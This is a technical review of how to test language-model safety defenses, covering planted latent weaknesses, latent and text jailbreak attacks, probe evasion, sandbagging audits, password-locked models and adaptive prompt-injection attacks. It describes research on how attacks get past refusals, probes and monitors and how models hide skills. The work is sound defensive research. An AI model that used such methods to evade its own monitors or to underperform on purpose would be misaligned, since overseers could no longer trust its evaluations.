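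On a set of 15 simple jailbreak prompts, the dissociated Llama failed on five and its original on none, while the dissociated Gemma did slightly better than its original and the dissociated Qwen slightly worse. For Llama, an exact paired test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, the lowest value possible when only five prompts differ. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, but it may equally be a real weakness that 15 prompts were too few to confirm. When they used an automated search to find text to add to each prompt, the attack succeeded on 52% of 25 requests against the dissociated Llama and 16% against the original. At least on that model, an attacker can exploit some of the weakness with text alone.

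They also trained a probe on each original model's activations to tell refusals from harmful answers, then applied it unchanged to the dissociated version. It separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly in both versions, and the average gap between its scores for refusals and harmful answers differed by at most 0.002 from one version to the other. An evaluator who used the probe to check for tampering would have found no sign of it.

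However, that result depends on which activations the probe used, and it used those from the answers. At the last token of the prompt, the dissociated models' middle-layer activations were 98% to 99% of the way from the original model's to those of an openly harmful model, even on prompts that the dissociated models went on to refuse. Measuring this required a harmful version of the same model, which an evaluator wouldn't normally have, but a probe on the prompt might still have done better than one on the answer.

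The latent attack easily distinguished the models. For each of 100 harmful requests, it used 16 gradient steps to search for a perturbation at the planted layer. The search had the same size limit as the planted vector but was not given its direction. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Original, attack | Original, random control | Dissociated, attack | Dissociated, random control |
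|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 1% | 54% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 5% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 12% | 82% | 7% |

The random controls never exceeded 12%, so the dissociated models are weak in particular directions rather than fragile in general. When the researchers copied a dissociated model's activations into its original, the original complied with 17% to 55% of requests, compared with 0% to 13% in a control, which shows that the defect is in the activations.

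This fits the procedure for mutation analysis, though Jiang and colleagues don't call it that. The three dissociated models are mutants of the three originals. The tests that only observe the model have a mutation score of 0/3, while the latent attack kills all three mutants.

However, the 3/3 score overstates the latent attack's strength, because all three mutants come from one operator and the attack received the correct layer and perturbation size in advance. The researchers also steered the dissociated Gemma along the harmful direction by 6% of the activation norm. This raised compliance from 0% to 96% at layer 13 and had no such effect at any other layer. An evaluator who ran the same test only at every fourth layer (4, 8, 12, 16 and so on) would have missed the weakness.

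Qwen is also a poor starting point for a mutant, because the original model gave harmful answers to 48% of requests under attack. That result would already contradict any reasonable claim that the model resists perturbations of this size.

Further training on harmful examples also distinguished the dissociated models from the originals. The dissociated models reached 80% compliance by the fifth training step, the first one the researchers checked, while the originals took 10 to 25 steps on average. The dissociated models also became compliant sooner when the examples came from an unrelated dataset, so the effect wasn't simply due to memorizing the data used to construct them.

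### The Latent Vulnerability Score

An attack success rate shows how often a model fails within a budget, but not how much perturbation the failure took. Jiang and colleagues propose the *Latent Vulnerability Score* (LVS) to combine the two. For a request *x* and a perturbation δ,

LVS(x) = max(S(y) − S(y′), 0) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖₂) + 0.0001),

where *y* is the normal answer, *y′* is the answer under the perturbation, and S is a harmlessness score from a separate model, with higher values for safer answers. The logarithm stops a few very large perturbations from dominating, and the small constant prevents division by zero. The score for a whole model is the median over all requests.

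At the planted layer, the dissociated models' LVS scores were 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as those of their originals. This is a useful signal, but it is based on only 24 requests, and for Qwen the 95% interval for the difference included zero (−0.10 to 0.22). An evaluator who relied on LVS alone could not have claimed to have detected the weakness planted in Qwen.

The LVS formula also has two weaknesses: the score changes little when a large perturbation doubles in size, and it becomes very high when the perturbation is tiny. If an attack lowers the harmlessness score by 1.5, LVS is 0.49 for a perturbation of norm 20, 0.40 for norm 40, and 30.7 for norm 0.05. This matters at the embedding layer, where a model first turns tokens into vectors and activations can be very small. The dissociated Llama scored 25.4 there and 0.71 at the layer with the planted weakness, so an evaluator who looked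 for the highest score would have investigated the wrong layer.

Prompt length also affects LVS, because the norm combines the changes at all tokens. A change of size 5 at every token has a norm of 5 × √16 = 20 on a 16-token prompt and 5 × √64 = 40 on a 64-token prompt. The longer prompt gets a lower score even if the attack does the same damage. Activation sizes also differ between models, so Jiang and colleagues compare scores only within a model family.

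A model that is already harmful scores near zero because it has no safety left to lose. The formula also sets negative values to zero, so an attack that makes 40% of the answers harmful without lowering the harmlessness of the rest gives a median of exactly zero.

The harmlessness score can be wrong too. At one of Qwen's last layers, LVS was 0.000 while a separate judge found harmful answers to 25% of the requests. Jiang and colleagues sensibly rely on the judge when they compare the attack with random controls. LVS is more useful for deciding which middle layers to examine than as a main result.

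### Hidden behaviors and locked skills

Other researchers plant flaws to test the people and tools that look for them. In an *auditing game*, a red team trains models with hidden flaws, and another team tries to find the flaws without knowing what was planted. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran one on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The red team built five models. Two were sandbagging, and three were harmless decoys, two of which had odd habits such as switching languages mid-reasoning.

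The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, and classified one of the five models correctly. It concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly.

The mutation score alone would not show this modest improvement. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each round (a different one each time), so it scored 1/2 both times, but the number of decoys it falsely accused fell from three to two. Like Yu and colleagues' equivalent mutants, the decoys penalize an auditor who accuses every model.

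*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditing tools on a larger scale, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, the guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which generated many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

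How the researchers planted a behavior mattered as much as which tool the agent had. They trained some models on documents describing the behavior and others on examples of it, then gave every model either weaker or stronger training not to confess. The agent's average success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination to 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that read or changed activations helped on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training. An evaluator who tests only one kind of mutant could easily choose the wrong tool.

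*Password-locked models* hide a skill instead of a behavior. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trains a model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. The locked model is a convenient test case because anyone with the password can confirm that it still has the skill. A method for drawing out hidden skills succeeds if it restores the performance without the password.

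*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a strong approach to eliciting sandbagged capability that needs only a few correct demonstrations. In the auditing game, a single demonstration restored both sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes also improved the decoys, so a jump in performance doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

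Changing activations seemed not to work on locked models until Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tried a different kind of edit in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Across 11 locked models, the new edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on multiple-choice questions, while random edits and added noise failed on all 11. On three of the models where earlier researchers had found that steering failed, it recovered 94%, 99% and only 44% of the gap. The earlier failures were evidently due more to the form of steering than to a general limit of activation edits. An evaluator whose latent attack fails to expose a planted weakness should consider the same explanation. However, the new edit could not restore coherent answers from a locked model to which the researchers had added representation rerouting.

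Locks can also be too easy to open. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that opening a weak lock is little evidence that a method works. They also require the model to keep the knowledge it is hiding. If training has erased the knowledge, no method could recover it, so the failure should not count against the method, just as an equivalent mutant should not count as a survivor. Further training opened most of the earlier designs they tested.

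Testing a method on several kinds of lock shows much more about whether it works in general than testing it on as many models that share one lock and differ only in their seed. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses three base models and four kinds of lock. Three of the locks need training, which the researchers repeated with five seeds, and the fourth is just a prompt, for a total of 3 × (3 × 5 + 1) = 48 models.

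### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A tester usually plants a flaw by briefly training a model on one narrow subject, whereas a natural flaw may emerge gradually from a huge and varied dataset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that narrow training can make planted flaws unrealistically easy to find. The researchers compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of their originals on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent with this information was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models.

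That study found that mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but a later one suggests that this remedy is unreliable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirks harder for one interpretability tool to find in two comparisons, easier in two, and about the same in four.

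Other choices made a larger difference. When the researchers trained a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk, the tool's average success rate fell from 41% to 16%. Blending the quirk into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, also tended to make it harder to find. Scores on ordinary planted flaws are therefore probably too optimistic, but there is no fixed amount by which to correct them. Wang and colleagues found that realism can make a flaw either easier or harder to see. They planted biases in medical models and read the models' activations with an interpretability tool. Racial bias was easier to see in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but gender bias was harder to see in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

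The objection that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones is much stronger against high scores than against low ones. Suppose the claim is that no perturbation within a certain budget makes a model comply. A dissociated model violates that claim, so a suite that passes such a model is inadequate for the claim, even if these models never occur naturally. Detecting every planted flaw shows only that the suite can find flaws of those kinds. Some real flaws will also be deliberate. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models are a fair stand-in for a malicious developer's work, though perhaps not for accidental sandbagging.

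Jiang and colleagues present their dissociated models only as proof that such models can exist. To look for natural cases, they tested five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 60 harmful requests each. The table shows how often four of these models gave harmful answers under a latent attack and under steering at 6% of the activation norm, with a random control for each.

| Model | Latent attack | Random control | Steering | Random control |
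|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin-2.9-Llama3-8B | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

The researchers included Dolphin, an uncensored model, for comparison. It complied with most requests whatever they did to it. The fifth model, a version of Llama-3-8B with representation rerouting, withstood all of these tests.

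Only Qwen showed a statistically significant difference. It complied with 16 requests under steering and eight under the random control (paired p = 0.008). The researchers made at least 16 such comparisons, covering one latent attack and three steering strengths for each of the four safety-trained models. After a standard correction for 16 comparisons, the 0.008 result is no longer significant, but the result at twice the steering strength (p = 0.001) still is. However, each steering test used a single random direction as its control, and Gu and colleagues' results varied widely with the random seed. Qwen may have a directed weakness, but it is much milder than the planted one.

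The survey is reassuring but too small to show that dissociated models are rare. Even if the four safety-trained models were a random sample of all such models, the true rate of strong cases could be as high as 53%, because at that rate the chance of finding none in four models is 0.47⁴, or about 5%. The steering direction was also calculated differently than in the main experiment, because released models have no openly harmful twin to compare with.

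Evaluators can also use flaws that they did not plant. An old version of a defense with a known bug makes a good mutant, as does last year's probe attached to this year's model. Evaluators can also use modified models that other people have released. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tested a scanner on 14 models, some with their safety training intact and others without it. The scanner reads activations without using harmful prompts, and it classified ten of the 14 models correctly. One model it missed had normal-looking activations but complied with 97% of harmful requests. This is the reverse of a dissociated model, and a suite of plain harmful prompts would have detected it.

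## Checking that the attack is strong enough

An attack that finds a weakness planted in one model may still fail on the defense under test, because defenses often disable attacks by accident. Most latent attacks follow a gradient, and if part of the defense makes that gradient zero or random, the attack finds nothing even when there are many failures to find. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. The safest check is to run the attack on a near-copy of the defense that is certain to contain a failure. Zimmermann and colleagues worked out how to build such a copy for image classifiers.

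### The binarization test

An image classifier usually has two parts. A *feature extractor* turns the image into a vector, and a *readout*, often linear, turns the vector into a score for each class. Zimmermann and colleagues leave the extractor alone, so that any obstacle it puts in an attack's way stays in place, and replace only the readout. The new readout has just two classes, which gives the *binarization test* its name. For each test image *x* and perturbation budget ε, the procedure is:

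1. Make 999 randomly altered copies of the image, each at most 95% of ε away from it. These copies and *x* itself are the *inner points*.
2. Make one altered copy that is exactly ε away. This is the planted point.
3. Run all the points through the feature extractor and train a readout that puts the inner points in class 0 and the planted point in class 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
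4. Rescale the readout's weights so that its scores cover the same range as the original's, because some attacks fail on very large or very small scores.
5. Run the attack from the original evaluation, with its original settings, on the new classifier.
6. Run a random attack that makes about as many guesses within the budget as the original attack makes queries.

The attack succeeds if it finds any point within the budget that the new readout puts in class 1, whether or not it is the planted point. At least one such point exists for every image, so a perfect attack would always succeed. In mutation analysis terms, each new classifier is a mutant that can't be equivalent to the original. The *test score* is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

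### Setting the difficulty

The *random attack success rate* (R-ASR) is the share of images on which the random attack succeeds. It measures how hard the test is. If the random attack succeeds on 80% of images, a high success rate for the attack being tested is weak evidence that it is strong.

R-ASR depends on the number of guesses as well as on the classifier. If a share *v* of the possible perturbations works, then *n* independent guesses include at least one success with probability

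1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

A random attack with 400 guesses, the number used in the published experiments, has a 75% chance of succeeding when only one perturbation in about 290 works. An attack that makes 10,000 queries should therefore be compared with a random attack that makes 10,000 guesses. Comparing it with one that makes only 400 would make it look better than it is.

An evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner points, or by moving the readout's decision boundary closer to the planted point, which leaves less room for other successes. Planting more points makes the test easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack never reaches that success rate on any version, it has failed the test. If it does, the evaluator looks at R-ASR for the version where it did. The table shows how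 to read some invented results.

| Test score | R-ASR | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | The attack passes |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | The test is too easy to show anything |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | Ease the test and repeat; if the score stays low, the attack fails |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | The attack is probably broken, since guessing works better |

Starting with the hardest version of the test matters because passing a weak attack is more dangerous than failing a good one. But a version that is too hard can fail a good attack, since the planted weakness may be harder to find than the real ones.

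A harder test can separate strong attacks from weak ones, as results for one defense show. Under three attacks, the defense's *robust accuracy* (the share of images classified correctly under attack) was 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted point, the scores of the two weaker attacks fell, while the strongest attack's score stayed at 1.00.

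### Defenses with a detector

Some defenses add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, much as a probe flags suspicious activations. An attack on such a defense succeeds only if it both fools the classifier and gets past the detector, so the evaluation has to test for both.

In the *regular test*, the detector must accept the planted point, so the tester keeps drawing points at distance ε until the detector accepts one, then trains the readout as before. Some attacks also need accepted inputs from the other class to imitate, so the tester supplies a few from outside the budget.

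An attack that ignores the detector could still pass the regular test, because a detector built for the original task may reject very little on this artificial task. The *inverted test* therefore reverses the detector's decisions. The planted point is now one that the detector would normally reject, and the attack succeeds only if it finds such a point.

The regular and inverted tests together catch an attack that ignores the detector. Suppose such an attack always fools the classifier, and the detector rejects a share *q* of the inputs the attack finds. The attack will score about 1 − *q* on the regular test and *q* on the inverted one, so it can't reach 0.95 on both.

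### What the test found

Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 images for each of the thirteen published evaluations. Three of the thirteen defenses had a detector. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Two of those eleven covered defenses that nobody had yet broken, and these two failed for quite different reasons.

In one evaluation, the attack had a test score of 0.04, meaning it missed the guaranteed weakness for 96% of the images. A bug in the evaluation code kept updating the running averages that some of the classifier's layers use to rescale activations, so the model changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.00, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

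The other defense had a detector that read the classifier's earlier activations, much like a probe. Its evaluation used an attack that was not designed to evade the detector. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. The researchers wrote a new attack designed to fool the classifier while matching the features of a normal image. It scored 0.99, and robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

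Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. One used a sound attack but gave it the wrong labels. The attack tried to move each image away from the class the model had predicted rather than from the correct class, so if the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't reveal this because its new classifier labels every original image correctly, which makes the predicted class and the correct class the same.

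The other flawed evaluation passed because the test was too easy. Its R-ASR was above 0.75, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't lower it even with 9,999 inner points. An evaluator who reads the R-ASR as well as the test score would not count this as a pass, so the integration bug was the only flaw the method could not detect.

For four defenses, a newer attack failed the test even though it had already broken the defense. A low test score therefore doesn't invalidate a failure that the attack has found. When an attack finds nothing, passing the test is necessary for trusting that result but not sufficient, because the planted weakness may be easier to find than the real ones and some bugs are in code that the test doesn't run.

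### Warning signs in an ordinary attack run

The binarization test requires a new classifier for every image. Evaluators can also look for signs of trouble in the attacks they were going to run anyway. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list several:

- With an unlimited budget, the attack should succeed every time.
- Raising the budget should never lower the success rate.
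- An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step.
- Doubling the number of steps should change almost nothing. If success rises, the search had not finished.
- An attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't, and both should beat random noise. There should be very few individual inputs on which only the weaker method succeeds.
- The same attack should succeed on a similar model without the defense.

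They also recommend trying any new attack on deliberately insecure models, an idea that the binarization test later turned into a recipe.

These checks have caught real mistakes. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examined Sabre, a published defense. In Sabre's original evaluation, the model was more accurate against a 100-step attack than against a one-step attack. More steps should have lowered its accuracy, so this result alone showed that something was wrong. Fixing a single line of code was enough to break the defense.

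The unlimited-budget check also works for inputs that can't change smoothly. Some malware detectors describe a program as a list of features that are each present or absent. One defense for such detectors kept more than 83.45% accuracy against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the perturbation. This should have been a warning that the attacks were too weak, since an attacker with no limit can change every feature. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) introduced an attack designed for such features, which succeeded 94.56% of the time against the same defense.

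Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such checks into six measurements that a program can make automatically.

| Warning sign | How the program detects it | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Use a smooth approximation of the step that blocks it |
| Unstable loss | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random changes |
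| Discarded success | The attack succeeded at an earlier step but returned a later, failed result | Keep the best result |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps supplied 1% or more of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The attack fools a simplified model but not the full defense | Include every part of the defense in the loss |
| Stuck search | The attack fails with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

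The *loss* is the number that the attack minimizes. Suppose the best loss falls from 5.0 to 1.0 over 100 steps, and 0.2 of that drop comes in the last ten steps. That is 5% of the total drop, so the search stopped too soon. Attack code can also have a bug that discards a success found during the search. This bug is easy to miss, and Pintor and colleagues found it in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks.

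The six measurements raised at least one warning for each of seven defenses whose original evaluations were flawed. Repairing those evaluations lowered the defenses' measured robust accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. The measurements raised no warnings for two sound evaluations, one of an undefended model and one of a model trained against attacks.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. Pintor and colleagues also ran two automated attacks on six well-regarded defenses, and every defense triggered the stuck-search warning on at least two of the ten images checked. They concluded that the published robustness figures might be unreliable. They may be right, but an attack can get stuck far outside the allowed budget and still work properly inside it. The warning is a good reason to try a different loss, but it is much weaker evidence that the defense will break.

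Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator fires. Carlini and colleagues describe their own checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that a useless defense could satisfy every item. An evaluator should run these checks early because they take little extra work, then test the attack on a planted weakness.

### Adapting the test to a probe

No published evaluation of a language model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the binarization test, so the adaptation here is untested. A probe is the natural place to start, because a linear probe is already a linear readout on top of a feature extractor, and activations can be perturbed as continuously as pixels.

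Suppose the attacker may alter activations at layer 15 and the probe reads layer 30. The evaluator takes a harmful request and draws 999 random perturbations at layer 15, each up to 95% of the budget, plus one at the full budget. The evaluator runs each perturbed version through to layer 30, then trains a new probe of the same form as the original to flag the unperturbed request and the 999 smaller perturbations but let the full-budget one through. With 4,096 entries per activation, a linear probe can almost always separate one point from 1,000 others. The evaluator then runs the original attack against the new probe, along with a random attack given the same number of tries to measure how difficult the new probe is to get past.

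The test is informative because there are layers between the attack and the probe. If the attacker can alter layer 30 itself, the test becomes trivial. A linear probe's score is *w · h + b*, where *w* holds the probe's weights, *h* is the activation and *b* is a constant. The gradient is *w* everywhere, so one step in the opposite direction is enough. Random guessing, by contrast, rarely works. A random perturbation of size ε typically moves the activation only ε/√4096 = ε/64 along any given direction. If the decision boundary is 0.1ε away, a random perturbation must be 6.4 standard deviations out to cross it, which happens less than once in ten billion tries.

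The attack would then score 1.00 with an R-ASR of zero, and the evaluator would have learned only that the code has the right sign and budget. R-ASR alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty in a space this large. Adding a one-step gradient attack as another control would help, because if it also scores 1.00, the test can't distinguish a careful attack from a crude one.

Probes can also mask gradients in predictable ways. Many convert their raw score into a probability, and a score of 20 becomes a probability so close to 1 that 16-bit arithmetic may round the gradient to zero. Pintor and colleagues describe an image defense with the same problem, whose robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1% once the attack used the raw scores. An attack on a probe should also use the raw score.

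Some probes raise an alarm when any single token scores too high. If an attack on such a probe tries to lower only the highest score, the gradient at each step comes from one token. If 50 tokens are over the threshold and each step fixes one of them, an attack with 20 steps will fail every time, and the probe will look robust. Lowering the sum of all the scores above the threshold lets the attack work on all of those tokens at once.

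The regular and inverted tests also work well for a model that refuses harmful requests and is monitored by a probe. In the regular version, the planted perturbation makes the model comply without setting off the probe. In the inverted version, only answers that set off the probe count as successes. An attack that scores well on one version and badly on the other probably isn't using the probe's output.

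In all of these tests, the new probe detects a random planted point that has nothing to do with harm. The tests can therefore show whether the attack can push activations through the layers in between, but they can't show whether the original probe's direction is unusually hard to move.

### When the model writes an answer

The binarization test doesn't directly apply to a model trained to refuse, because the model has no two-class readout to replace. Its last layer scores every possible next token, and whether the model has failed depends on its whole answer. *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* partly solves this by treating refusal as the decision boundary of a linear probe. An attacker tries to push a harmful request's activation from the refusing side to the complying side. An evaluator could run the binarization test on that probe, but crossing the probe's boundary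 doesn't guarantee that the model will write anything harmful.

Planting a vector in the model itself, as Jiang and colleagues did with their dissociated models, is closer to the real task. At the planted layer of the dissociated Gemma, steering worked 96% of the time, while the latent attack, with the same size limit, worked 54% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have differed in their requests and in the tokens they altered. Still, the attack may have missed over 40% of the failures within its reach, even though it easily beat random noise.

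The evaluator first adds the planted vector to each request and keeps only the requests that then produce harmful answers. Suppose the vector works on 90 requests out of 100, and the attack succeeds on 72 of those 90. The attack's test score is 0.80, which is below the pass mark. The judge also limits the score. If it recognizes only 90% of harmful answers, even a perfect attack that gets one answer per request will score about 0.90, so the evaluator has to correct for the judge's misses or have people read the apparent failures.

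The unlimited-budget check applies directly at the last layer. An attacker with no limit there can choose activations that make almost any next token the most likely one, and so can control the whole answer. If an attack aimed at a prewritten harmful answer still fails, the attack or the judge is faulty. At earlier layers, an unlimited attack is likely to succeed, but not certain to.

The rule that a larger budget never lowers success holds when the attack may use any amount up to the budget. Gu and colleagues' attack instead always adds a vector of the full size. A very large vector can turn the answer into nonsense, which their judge counts as safe, so success could fall as the budget grows even if the code has no bug.

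The warning about wrong targets applies especially to representation rerouting. Many attacks on language models only try to make a harmful opening line more likely, and a rerouted model may produce that line and then gibberish. The loss will then be low even though the attack failed. An evaluator should count how often the attack reaches its target text without producing a harmful answer. If this happens often, the evaluator should aim the attack at a longer part of the answer.

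### Attacks that search for text

Text is the hardest case because an attack can't change a prompt gradually. The smallest possible change is one token, and even that can change the meaning a lot. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that attacks with full access to a model could generally break undefended image classifiers of any size. Attacks that search for text are much less dependable, and the same paper concludes that relying on current ones leads to overestimates of robustness. An evaluator should therefore always run a text attack on the undefended model first.

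One compromise is to alter the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before they reach the first layer. These *embedding-space attacks* are continuous, so the binarization test would apply. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) describes them as extremely fast but impractical for real attackers, who can usually submit only text. Passing the test with such an attack would not show whether a separate search for prompts is strong enough.

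The rule that gradients should beat random choices is also less reliable for text. GCG, a common attack, uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compared it with a version that chose replacements at random, and on a Qwen model the random version did as well or sometimes better. With images, this result would strongly suggest gradient masking. With text, the more likely explanation is that gradients are a poor guide to which whole token to substitute. Either way, using gradients added little to the attack's strength on that model.

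Ordinary bugs affect an attack's strength at least as much as gradients do. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for attacking language models, fixed several mistakes in how existing tools convert text into tokens. The fixes raised the GCG attack's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with no change to the weights, test data or attack algorithm. Existing tools also let through token sequences that no typed text could produce, because neighboring pieces of text can merge into different tokens when joined. Stricter filtering caught extra invalid sequences in 94% of 3,000 attack runs.

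Answers can also change when a model processes several prompts together. In the toolbox's tests, only 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers with the standard code matched the ones it gave to the same prompts one at a time, compared with 71% after a fix. An attack could therefore succeed during the search and fail in the final evaluation, or the reverse. Rerunning a sample of prompts one at a time would reveal this.

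*AdversariaLLM* also checks the model's answer at every step of the attack, which prevents the discarded-success bug. But with each extra answer, the judge could mistake a failed attack for a successful one. In the study that compared GCG with random replacement, the automated judge caught every successful attack on Qwen, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful had worked. People should confirm the successes before they count toward a test score.

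An evaluator could plant a weakness that text can trigger by training the model to comply whenever a prompt contains a secret string, but finding the string would usually be too hard a test. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² strings of 20 tokens, and the model's answers may give no sign that a guess is close, so a strong attack would fail along with a weak one. A fairer test would train the model to comply with many related phrases and to refuse less firmly when a phrase comes close to one of them. The evaluator can then adjust the number of phrases that trigger compliance until random search rarely succeeds, just as Zimmermann and colleagues adjust the number of planted points.

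## Which forms of adversarial search give the strongest evidence

Even an attack that finds every planted weakness is poor evidence about real attackers if they could never carry it out. Evaluators of language models commonly use seven forms of search. They can run a fixed set of prompts, reuse attacks developed on another model, or search for new text that beats the specific defense being tested. They can also change the activations by adding random noise, steering along a chosen direction, or optimizing a latent attack. Finally, they can change the weights by fine-tuning the model.

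Which attackers a result applies to depends on how much access the search needed. A successful attack also works for attackers with more access. If a prompt gets real help from a chatbot, someone who has downloaded the model can use the same prompt. A success doesn't apply to attackers who lack the access it needed, such as a chatbot user who can't add a vector to layer 12. A failed search can apply to attackers with less access, but only if it covered everything they can do. Much of the disagreement about latent attacks is over whether they cover everything an attacker can do with text.

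### Fixed prompts and borrowed attacks

A fixed prompt set tests how a defense handles requests that somebody has already written. If a prompt gets past the defense, that is strong evidence of a weakness, since any user could type the same words, but if every prompt fails, that is only weak evidence that the defense works, because the best-known sets are public and developers may have trained the defense on them or on very similar prompts.

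Transferred attacks are prompts that an attacker developed on one model and tries on another. They measure how much of a weakness the two models share, which varies widely. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested one such attack on six older models. The attack succeeded on every request to Vicuna, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, but on 44% for Claude Sonnet 4, 9% for GPT-4o and 2% for Llama 2. GPTFuzzer, an attack that relies on a second language model, had a lower average over the six but succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4o and 39% to Llama 2. An evaluator who chose the attack with the higher average would have used a much weaker attack on those two models.

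Results about defenses don't transfer reliably between models either. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested a defense that paraphrases prompts. It cut attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Mistral-7B the rate was 50% without the defense and 60% with it. The Mistral grading was rule-based and provisional, so the increase may not be real, but the defense clearly did not help Mistral nearly as much as it helped Llama.

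### Attacks designed for the defense

An adaptive search over text uses the system's responses to choose its next attempt. It can use gradients to choose tokens, another language model to write and revise prompts, or people to do this by hand. Each method measures what an attacker with similar skill and time could achieve. A successful attack is direct evidence against a safety claim about ordinary users. If the search finds no successful attack, that is the best available evidence for the claim, but its strength depends on how capable the attackers were.

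In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero. They used a gradient method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack, and an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote promising attempts. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Attack success exceeded 90% against most of the defenses.

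Most of the 12 defend against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. One of these, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on examples of attacks. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Two others are designed to keep the model's attention on the user's request, and the attack success rate against them rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. Only one of the 12, representation rerouting, works on activations. The attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against it on 100% of harmful test requests.

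Strong search accounted for most of the success of attacks on a defense called MELON, but knowing the design also helped. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarizing task. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON flags them as caused by hidden instructions. The evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design, and 95% of the time with a full description. An evaluation that hid the design from its attackers would have understated the attack success rate by 19 percentage points.

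The study is less useful for ranking the forms of search, because the researchers chose whichever attack they expected to work best on each defense. They used the gradient method on only one defense, where it succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning succeeded 98%. On a subset of scenarios, they compared the evolutionary search with human competitors. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. The difference may be due to effort, since hundreds of people were competing for money. Still, an evaluator who ran only the search would have reported nearly a third of those scenarios as safe.

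An attack described as adaptive can still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been evaluated with adaptive attacks. A common mistake in those evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

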